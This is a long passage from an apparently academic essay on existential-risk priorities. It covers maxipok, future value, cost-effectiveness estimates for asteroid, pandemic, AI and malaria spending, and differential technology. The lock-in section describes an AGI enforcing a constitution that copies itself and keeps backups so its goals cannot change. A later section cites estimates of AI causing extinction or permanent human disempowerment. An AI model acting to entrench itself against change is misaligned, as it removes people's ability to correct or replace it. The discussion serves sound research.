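A further difficulty, which Beckstead and Thomas noted, is that a similar limit on the badness of suffering is less plausible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. We could let this happen, or build a machine that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, we should build the machine only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. (MacAskill and Assadi mistakenly say that the chance of the painless ending must be below 10 per cent.) Many people would be about that cautious, which suggests that the badness of suffering keeps growing with its amount.

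If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, very bad futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and dichotomy fails. Survival might be bad in expectation. A civilisation could reach roughly 10^22 star systems, so if one solar system is enough to get close to the limit on goodness, the worst possible future could be about 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Even a 1 in 10^22 chance of that future would outweigh everything good about surviving. A commenter on the forum version replies that people in such a future would end their lives, unless someone was deliberately keeping them in pain as a threat. That lowers the scenario's probability, but hardly to below 1 in 10^22. The better reply is that a donor who adopted the limit to avoid fanaticism shouldn't let a probability that small decide whether she wants humanity to survive.

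### The best uses of resources

The third argument is that the best use of matter and energy may be vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as typical beneficial ones, a civilisation that doesn't produce valorium achieves less than a thousandth of what it could. Almost every future would then be either excellent or comparatively worthless.

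Whether this is true depends on how future people are likely to use their resources. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is a bad reason to believe it, just as the fact that almost all of them aren't cars is a bad reason to think a car company is unlikely to make one.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy. If the bliss lasted five seconds, this trade would make it about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence of large differences, but a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand.

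Research on perception suggests smaller differences. The felt intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of felt intensity. There is some indication that pleasure works similarly. People's preferences also suggest smaller differences. Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years worth nothing. If they are right, the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best they have had.

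But people may be unable to imagine much better experiences. Natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense joy in humans, since an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes and nothing can improve them as much in that time. Designers of future minds wouldn't have to preserve this imbalance. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the third argument, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

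### Dividing resources among groups

MacAskill and Assadi also make two general objections to dichotomy. The first is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. Suppose valorium is a thousand times as good as anything else, and the groups that produce it control 30 per cent of all resources. The future then has 0.3 + 0.7/1,000 of the value of the best possible future, or about 30 per cent. If those groups controlled a different share, the figure could be almost anything between zero and 100 per cent.

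This would give a donor an alternative to reducing existential risk. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 of the best possible future. Raising the share of the valorium producers by one percentage point is worth about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, three times as much. Whether she should choose this alternative depends on which is easier to change and whether she can tell which groups have the right values.

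A comment on the forum version argues that dividing space among enough groups could actually support dichotomy. If 10,000 independent groups each had a 30 per cent chance of using their resources well, the share of resources used well would almost always be between 28 and 32 per cent. Nearly all surviving futures would therefore be about equally good, and the main priority would be avoiding extinction before the division.

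This is a good reply if each group's values are independent of what people do today. But if the groups all inherit their values or laws from a common source, changing that source could raise every group's chance from 30 to 31 per cent. The futures would still cluster tightly, but around a slightly higher value. So Dichotomy requires both that futures cluster tightly and that nobody can change the value they cluster around.

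### Uncertainty about dichotomy

The second general objection is that nobody can be sure of dichotomy, the view that futures fall into two clusters rather than vary continuously. Our overall probability distribution is therefore a mixture of the two possibilities, which leaves a substantial chance of intermediate outcomes.

In Strong World Government, suppose that later generations will either undo the harm almost at once, as the convergence argument predicts, or lose 5 per cent of the future's value. The expected loss exceeds the break-even figure of 1 per cent if the harm has more than a 20 per cent chance of being permanent. A supporter of the world government therefore needs to be at least 80 per cent confident of convergence.

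This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not dichotomy is true. If the stakes are much higher when it is true, the donor might reasonably concentrate on that case. For example, one might think that societies would converge only if there are objective moral truths, and that less is at stake if there aren't any. MacAskill and Assadi reply that even if such truths exist, people might ignore them and so fail to converge.

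The idea that the best uses of resources are vastly better raises the stakes more directly, but weighing it this way soon leads to fanaticism. Suppose a donor measures every theory against the value of an ordinary good life. She has 60 per cent credence that valorium is ten times as good, 10 per cent that it is a thousand times as good, and 1 per cent that it is a hundred thousand times as good. These possibilities add 6, 100 and 1,000 to its expected value, so the least likely one contributes the most. If she adds more extreme theories and her credence in them falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the total grows without limit. Other ways of comparing theories avoid this. One is to treat the best possible future as equally good on every theory, but then valorium no longer raises the stakes.

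### Which changes could last

Another defence of maxipok doesn't rely on dichotomy. It says that only existential catastrophes may have lasting effects, and that the effects of everything else, including world wars and revolutions in moral values, may eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism and argue that it supports a different rule. If even global dictatorships always fall eventually, extinction is the only catastrophe with permanent effects. A donor should then maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, the rule that favoured policy A in the earlier table.

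They add that such a donor would have no reason to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, because machines that killed everyone would be a civilisation of human origin. This claim is too strong if she cares about what kind of civilisation survives. For example, she could adopt Greaves's definition of extinction and worry that the machines wouldn't be conscious.

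MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism because they think this century may bring lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction. One way it could happen is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't changed.

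A comment on the forum version questions whether lock-in would last forever. The system would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it pursues its goals or even how it understands the concepts they contain. A constitution that protects "persons", for example, might survive word for word while the system's idea of a person changed completely. Copying prevents accidental changes, but the designers would still have to decide how the system should handle cases they never imagined. The argument for lock-in makes it quite plausible that it would last thousands of years, but is weaker evidence that it would last billions.

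The other way is through the division of space. Attackers would have to cross light years to reach another star system, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defence is much easier than attack, whoever settles a star system first might keep it indefinitely. But this argument relies on guesses about what weapons a far more advanced civilisation would have.

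A change needn't be permanent from the beginning to have permanent effects. A dictator who expects to rule for ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to make the regime permanent.

Whether maxipok gives the right answer depends heavily on how long an effect lasts. If the world government's 5 per cent loss applied to only part of the future, that part would have to contain a fifth of the future's value before the loss outweighed removing a 1 per cent risk. That would take 200 million years for a civilisation that would otherwise flourish steadily for a billion years, but only about 200 years if humanity will probably last just another thousand. The high later risks that Thorstad considers therefore make it easier for institutional reform to compete with reducing existential risk, although both are then worth much less in absolute terms.

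### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. These challenges include preventing existential catastrophes, but also deciding what rights digital minds should have and who may own the resources of other star systems.

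People could delay irreversible decisions, for instance by writing treaties that later generations must renew, or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. They could also try to improve these decisions by keeping any single country or company from controlling AGI and by encouraging more moral reflection before they are made.

MacAskill had already discussed these subjects in Better Futures, a series of essays published in August 2025 that includes "Persistent Path-Dependence" and, with Fin Moorhouse, "No Easy Eutopia". An example shows why somebody might prefer this kind of work. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and, if it does, would achieve half of the best possible value. The expected value is then 45 per cent of the best. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 50 per cent. Making the future as good as possible, without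 changing the risk, would raise it to 90 per cent.

The second problem is nine times as large, but Beckstead's warning about size applies here too. People know some ways to make a pandemic less deadly. It is much less clear how anyone today could improve the constitution of another star system, and a badly chosen reform could lock in its designers' mistakes.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The best defence of maxipok comes from another comment on *Against Maxipok*. The commenter points out that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which is neither true nor false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. An example like Strong World Government proves that maxipok sometimes fails, but doesn't provide a better rule. The commenter also doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the strict version that MacAskill and Assadi attack.

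The same comment suggests a weaker form of dichotomy. Of the things people could lock in with predictable effects, most of those that lead away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. These would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already count them. This is a guess, and it allows for exceptions, such as an even division of space between a good civilisation and a bad one. If it is right, maxipok might work well in practice even though futures can in principle have any value.

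Another commenter notes that maxipok is easier for governments to agree on. The United States, China and Russia could all promise not to do anything that might end the world, even though they disagree about almost everything they would want to make permanent. This is a strong practical advantage, but it is greatest for extinction risks, because governments would find it harder to agree on which regimes count as permanent tyrannies.

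Some people on both sides of this dispute favour the same project. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom called it promising to create a civilisation that can be trusted to settle moral questions well and to find compromises where it can't. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends preparing for a good process of collective reflection, as a complement to reducing existential risk. It advises against committing to a particular process yet, because nobody knows what a good one requires. A donor who followed this advice could support treaties with renewal clauses without first deciding what the best future looks like. She would still have to check that the delay didn't leave humanity exposed to a danger that a quicker decision would have removed.

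## Ranking interventions by expected value and cost

Maxipok and expected value both give a donor a goal, but to choose between grant proposals she also has to know what her money would achieve. One proposal might fund a search for asteroids and another might improve hospitals in poor countries. Their budgets differ, and the probabilities of the dangers they address differ by a factor of thousands. Several researchers have tried to compare such proposals on a common scale. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use.

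### The calculation

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose biosecurity figures Thorstad criticised, used a formula that works for any kind of disaster. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), they calculated

cost per year of life saved = C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of disasters of a given kind in a century, L is the years of life lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. Extinction can happen only once, so for extinction N is its probability.

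Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of a disaster that kills 100 million people by a tenth, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000. It would save 0.001 × 0.1 × 100 million = 10,000 lives in expectation, at $100,000 each. If each victim would have lived another 50 years, the programme costs $2,000 per year of life saved.

Cost is usually the easiest number to find, though researchers often have to take it from a programme with a different purpose. For example, AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* takes its figure for asteroid defence, $250 million a year, from a 2010 report. That money would have paid for a deflection test and for tracking 90 per cent of nearby objects at least 140 metres across. A 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region but is far too small to threaten humanity.

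Estimates of the probability come from past frequencies where these exist, as with asteroid impacts, and otherwise from models or expert opinion. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that anything capable of causing extinction must be either historically very rare or unprecedented, which makes every estimate deeply uncertain.

The fraction of the risk that an intervention would remove is often the least well-supported number in the calculation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. For diseases that could kill everyone, they lowered this to 1 per cent, because somebody who designed such a disease would probably design it to defeat medical treatment. Lowering the estimate is sensible, but nobody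 has evidence that the right number is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 or 5.

The value at stake depends on whether future lives count and how many there will probably be. To estimate a programme's expected value, researchers multiply this value by the probability of an existential catastrophe and the fraction of that probability the programme would remove, so errors in the three estimates also multiply. A researcher who overestimates each one tenfold will overestimate the programme's value a thousandfold.

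### When the analysis itself may be wrong

In 2013, Bostrom pointed out another source of error, using an argument by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When scientists report that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a serious mistake may be much larger than the probability they report.

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their calculation has a crucial flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10^-7 to the risk, which is a hundred times the risk the physicists calculated.

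This is a good reason not to treat a tiny reported probability as final, but it doesn't make every programme against the danger more valuable. A programme reduces the additional risk only if it would still work if the physicists are wrong. In this example, the money might be best spent on a second team to check the calculation.

For the same reason, a donor should be suspicious of programmes that look extraordinarily good. Someone who claims to have found a way to halve the risk of extinction for $10,000 is much more likely to be mistaken than right. A donor who estimates the value of a hundred proposals and funds the one with the highest estimate will also tend to have overestimated its value.

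### Three programmes at the same price

Suppose three programmes cost the same.

- Programme A saves 100,000 people alive today for certain.
- Programme B lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million.
- Programme C lowers by one in ten thousand the probability of a disaster that would kill 800 million people. Humanity would recover from 99 per cent of such disasters, and the other 1 per cent would lead to permanent collapse.

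If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, B saves 10^-6 × 8 × 10^9 = 8,000 lives in expectation, and C saves 10^-4 × 800 million = 80,000. A donor with a person-affecting view should therefore choose A.

The ranking changes if she expects 10^16 future lives, Bostrom's lowest figure, and counts them all. B is then worth 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10^10 lives. C prevents a permanent collapse with probability 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6, so it is also worth about 10^10 lives.

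| Programme | Present lives | Present and future lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 8,000 | about 10^10 |
| C | 80,000 | about 10^10 |

C does as much to protect the long-term future as B, even though humanity would almost always recover from the disaster that C prevents. C also saves ten times as many present lives, so a donor who can't decide how much future people matter should prefer it to B. If she chooses C over A, she gives up only a fifth of A's benefit to people alive today, and she gains 10^10 lives if future people count fully.

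The tie between B and C depends on the 1 per cent chance of permanent collapse. If it were 0.1 per cent, C would be worth a tenth as much as B for the long-term future, and if it were 5 per cent, C would be worth five times as much. Bostrom's worry that money would go to disasters with little existential risk is justified when this percentage is very small. Civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so nobody has good evidence about how often it would recover.

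The table also omits any effect A might have on existential risk. Bostrom argued that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit of saving them. Even a change of 10^-11 in existential risk would be worth 100,000 lives, as many as A saves directly, so it would either double A's value or cancel it. But to match B, A would have to lower existential risk by one in a million, and there is no obvious reason to expect such a large effect from saving 100,000 people.

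### Asteroids and pandemics

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) gives an early estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical defence system against asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. Matheny assumed that the system would halve the risk. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he found that it would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved.

Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007) estimated that a system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would cost $2.50 per year of life saved. The estimate counts future generations, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years. "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, adopted the same assumption. If other dangers would end humanity in a thousand years anyway, the asteroid system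 would cost about 1,600 times as much per year of life, or $4,000.

For biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no good way to estimate the probability of extinction, so they tried three.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent from a natural one.

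Another method began with accidents in laboratories that make flu viruses more dangerous. An earlier risk assessment had put the annual chance of a resulting pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent for American laboratories. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries. They then guessed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse.

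They also extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern held at every scale, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that a tenth of those attacks would eventually cause extinction, and made a similar calculation for wars.

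They priced a century of better health systems at $250 billion. With 10^16 years of life at stake, the results were as follows.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Laboratory pandemics | 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past wars and attacks | 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 |

By comparison, they calculated that the same spending would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved if its only benefit were to reduce deaths from biological attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. They concluded that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity.

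This comparison leaves out the disasters in between, which include the worst natural pandemics. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people. Suppose one pandemic that bad would occur in the next century, and better health systems had a 20 per cent chance of preventing it. If each victim lost 50 years, the systems would save 50 million × 50 × 0.2 = 500 million years of life in expectation, at $500 each. That is cheaper than the most pessimistic estimate for preventing extinction, and the calculation requires no assumption about future generations.

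The same hospitals and laboratories provide both benefits, so the donor doesn't have to choose between them. Better health systems are a real example of programme C. The case for them holds even if the estimates of extinction risk are far too high.

### Adding AI and malaria to the ranking

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the effects on the far future matter most. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares several ways of reducing existential risk with one of the best ways to save lives now, distributing insecticide-treated bednets. The nets prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

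They considered two kinds of spending on asteroids. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that had found over 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least one kilometre across and covered over 99 per cent of the sky for those at least ten kilometres across. They used Toby Newberry's estimate that finding the remaining ten-kilometre asteroids would cost at most another $1.2 billion. The chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assumed that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people remove 5 per cent of that risk. Spending the $1.2 billion would therefore lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion.

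For pandemics, they left out the survey and used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other figures, which gave an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000. For AI, they had no hard evidence on cost-effectiveness, so they relied on judgement. They assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century was at least 0.1 per cent, and guessed that $1 billion of well-chosen research and policy work would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

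"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares interventions using expected future populations of 10^14, 10^18 and 10^24. The table shows expected lives saved per $100 for each population, with an extra column for Bostrom's estimate of 10^16.

| Spending | 10^14 | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Asteroid survey to 2012 | 0.05 | 5 | 500 | 500 million |
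| Health systems | 0.02 | 2 | 200 | 200 million |
| Remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The order of the first four rows is the same in every column, because each calculation multiplies a reduction in risk by the same number of future lives. A donor who has already decided to work on reducing extinction risk can therefore choose among these programmes without knowing that number, and needs it only to compare them with bednets. On Bostrom's lowest estimate, health systems do about 80 times as well as bednets, while searching for the remaining asteroids does about one-eighth as well.

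The two asteroid rows show how quickly returns can diminish. Each dollar spent on the earlier survey did over a thousand times as much good as a dollar would do now, because astronomers have already found most of the dangerous objects. Donors need to know what their next dollar will achieve, and the average for a whole field can be a very bad guide to that. The same caution applies to AI, where Greaves and MacAskill based their case partly on how little money the field was receiving in 2021.

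AI ranks first, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for it would have to be 5,000 times too high for health systems to match it. But a guess about how much risk $1 billion removes can easily be wrong by a large factor, and some AI research might increase the danger. Spending on asteroids is much less likely to increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

The method of combining conflicting estimates also makes a large difference. Greaves and MacAskill averaged the pandemic estimates with a geometric mean, which prevents the highest from dominating. Suppose a donor gives two estimates of extinction risk, 1 in 50 and 1 in 600,000, each a 50 per cent chance of being right. Their geometric mean is about 1 in 5,500, but her overall probability of extinction is their ordinary average, about 1 in 100, which is the correct figure for calculating expected value.

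The informal survey is the least reliable source, but it can account for most of the donor's answer even if she mostly disbelieves it. If she gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being right, it still contributes 0.01 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000 to the probability of extinction, over four times as much as the 1 in 22,000 from the other methods. Bostrom's point about flawed analyses applies here too.

### What governments should pay for their own citizens

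A government can find these programmes worthwhile without counting benefits to future generations. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

These agencies measure the benefit of safety by what people are willing to pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

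Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their proposed package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 180,000 of the country's 330 million people in expectation. At $7 million per life, this benefit is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive now.

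They chose most of these assumptions to make the package look worse, and they think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

The main weakness is that they don't derive the 0.1 percentage points from evidence about each measure. Instead, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible, but it gives a single estimate for very different measures. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, about $300 billion is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI. If the AI work alone accounted for a fifth of the reduction, it would provide about $129 billion in benefits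 for at most $10 billion. The rest of the package could then be less cost-effective than the package as a whole.

For pandemics, they also offer an argument that doesn't depend on estimates of unprecedented events. One estimate of Covid-19's total cost to the United States is $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, the annual risk is 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.8 per cent is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that and reduce the risk by more.

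The economist Charles Jones reaches a much larger figure for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year for twenty years.

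The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be $10,000 per person, or about half a per cent of GDP a year over the same period. Jones therefore also uses a model that accounts for effectiveness. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

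One per cent of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. They priced a short list of research and policy work, whereas Jones's answer depends on how much risk each additional dollar removes. His result is a good reason to look for more ways to spend money on AI safety, but it doesn't show that people have already found $300 billion worth.

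One can make a similar case for asteroid defence. Boslough (2019) discusses a rough estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees that reducing asteroid risk is worth $1 billion a year. Rees assumes that an impact every few million years kills a billion people, values each life at several million dollars, and adds a recovery that costs ten years of world GDP. With one impact every five million years, $4 million per life and an annual world GDP of $100 trillion, the total loss is $5,000 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Humanity survives the impact in this calculation, so the result doesn't depend on extinction.

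### Where the case from present lives stops

These analyses support much of what a totalist would fund, because most disasters that could end humanity would also kill enormous numbers of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations.

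They give two reasons. The best measures against extinction already pass the ordinary test, and further measures tend to achieve less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous engineered virus starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and an early warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once the warning system is in place, adding safer research removes only another quarter of a point.

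This makes their conclusion plausible, but the example is hypothetical. An expensive measure might still remove a lot of risk if it addressed a danger that the cheaper ones didn't. Even a small remaining difference would matter greatly to someone who counts 10^16 future lives.

The difference is clearest for refuges, which are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose a refuge for 5,000 people costs $1 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill everyone outside. The refuge would save five lives in expectation, at $200 million each, which is far more than any government would normally pay. If the survivors could rebuild civilisation, leading to 10^16 future lives, a totalist would value the refuge at 0.001 × 10^16 = 10^13 lives.

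Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion annually. They oppose going further partly because a government that imposed extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk would lose their support.

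Measuring benefit in deaths prevented also gives little weight to existential catastrophes that kill few people. A permanent world dictatorship might take power while killing almost no one, and its subjects might live as long as people do now. Cost-benefit analysis could include what people would pay to avoid living under it, but Shulman and Thornley's calculation for AI covers only deaths.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, observes that views that count only present people give most weight to risks in the near future. Someone who is 40 today has little to lose from a disaster in 2100. If most of the danger comes after 2080, preventing it would bring little benefit to most people alive today, though a totalist could value it almost as much as preventing a disaster next year.

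A programme that is good value for the American government may not be good value for an impartial donor. Worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package saves 0.001 × 5 billion = 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With their more realistic risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. That is far below the $11.8 million at which American agencies value a life, but still four times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A donor who counts only present people could consistently urge her government to fund the package and give her own money to malaria prevention.

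Particular programmes could do better. *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, another forum post, estimates that preventing nuclear war could save the life of someone alive today for $1,250. It assumes a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war this century, five billion deaths if it happens, and that $25 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. If the chance of war were 5 per cent, the cost would be $10,000 per life. On these figures, preventing nuclear war saves lives for less money than bednets only if the chance of war is above 12.5 per cent.

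### How far estimates of the risk disagree

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war fall on both sides of that threshold. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent over the next hundred years, and Shulman and Thornley put the risk of nuclear war at about 3 per cent. In 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 11 per cent chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Luisa Rodriguez combined several forecasts into an annual chance of 0.38 per cent for a war between the United States and Russia, or about 32 per cent over a century if it stays constant.

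In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Ord gave 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave more than 10 per cent by 2070. These estimates look fairly close, but Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

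Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different events. In 2025, Metaculus forecasts implied a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen will reduce the world's population by at least a tenth over a five-year period before 2100. That would be a disaster on the scale of the one programme C prevents. If 1 per cent of such pandemics led to permanent collapse or extinction, the existential risk from them would be 0.076 per cent. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 3 per cent, about forty times as high. His estimate would be consistent with the Metaculus forecasts only if about 40 per cent of these pandemics destroyed humanity's future.

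The next table repeats the comparison between health systems and bednets for these two estimates and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest one. It gives expected lives saved per $100, again assuming that spending $250 billion removes 1 per cent of the existential risk. The column for present lives assumes that everyone dies in the catastrophe and excludes smaller pandemics.

| Existential risk from pandemics | 8 billion present lives | 10^14 future lives | 10^16 future lives |
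|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.001 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 0.076% | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 0.00016% | 0.00000005 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Bednets rank higher in the first column and health systems rank higher in the last, at every risk estimate. The ranking depends on the estimate only in the middle column, where health systems rank higher at all but the lowest risk. So for many donors, the disagreement among forecasters matters less than whether those donors count future people and how many they expect there to be after allowing for later risks.

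For a government that counts only its own citizens, the level of risk matters more. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. If their package removes the same fraction of the risk whatever its level, its benefits exceed its cost only when the risk over a century is at least 11 per cent on their cautious assumptions, or 1 per cent on the assumptions they consider more realistic. Forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten could therefore still agree that the package is worth funding, as long as it is as effective as Shulman and Thornley think.

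Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research on the risks before governments commit large sums based on such unreliable estimates. A donor can calculate how much that research is worth. Suppose a biosecurity programme is equally likely to do ten times as much good per dollar as bednets or none at all. On average it does five times as much, so without further information she should fund it. If she could learn from a study which is true, she would fund the programme half the time and bednets the other half, averaging 5.5 times as much good as bednets alone. She should therefore be willing to spend up to about 9 per cent of her budget on the study.

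## Coercion, surveillance and delay: contested policy conclusions

Some of the policies that Bostrom derived from his framework involve governments restricting research, watching their citizens, attacking other countries or postponing a technology that might save lives. Unlike donations for vaccines or an asteroid survey, these policies are imposed on people. The case for them rests on the same enormous stakes, so they show what the argument for priority could commit people to.

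### Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones

The mildest of these policies is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought some people would always violate bans on technologies with large commercial potential. That is tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for robots that copy themselves in the wild, because one violation could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

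Suppose a new weapon will become available in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and each year between them carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18 per cent. If people delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 4 per cent. Delaying both by two years leaves the risk at 18 per cent, so slowing all research equally would postpone the danger without reducing it.

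In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and less on biological weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he added that scientists shouldn't work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for easier access to nuclear weapons.

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. In 2002, Bostrom called these neutral for security, but he welcomed them when they came from countries "we identify as responsible". This exception is a weak point because rival governments each tend to consider themselves the responsible one, so if they all followed the rule, they would all develop these technologies faster.

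### Treaties, holdouts and pre-emptive force

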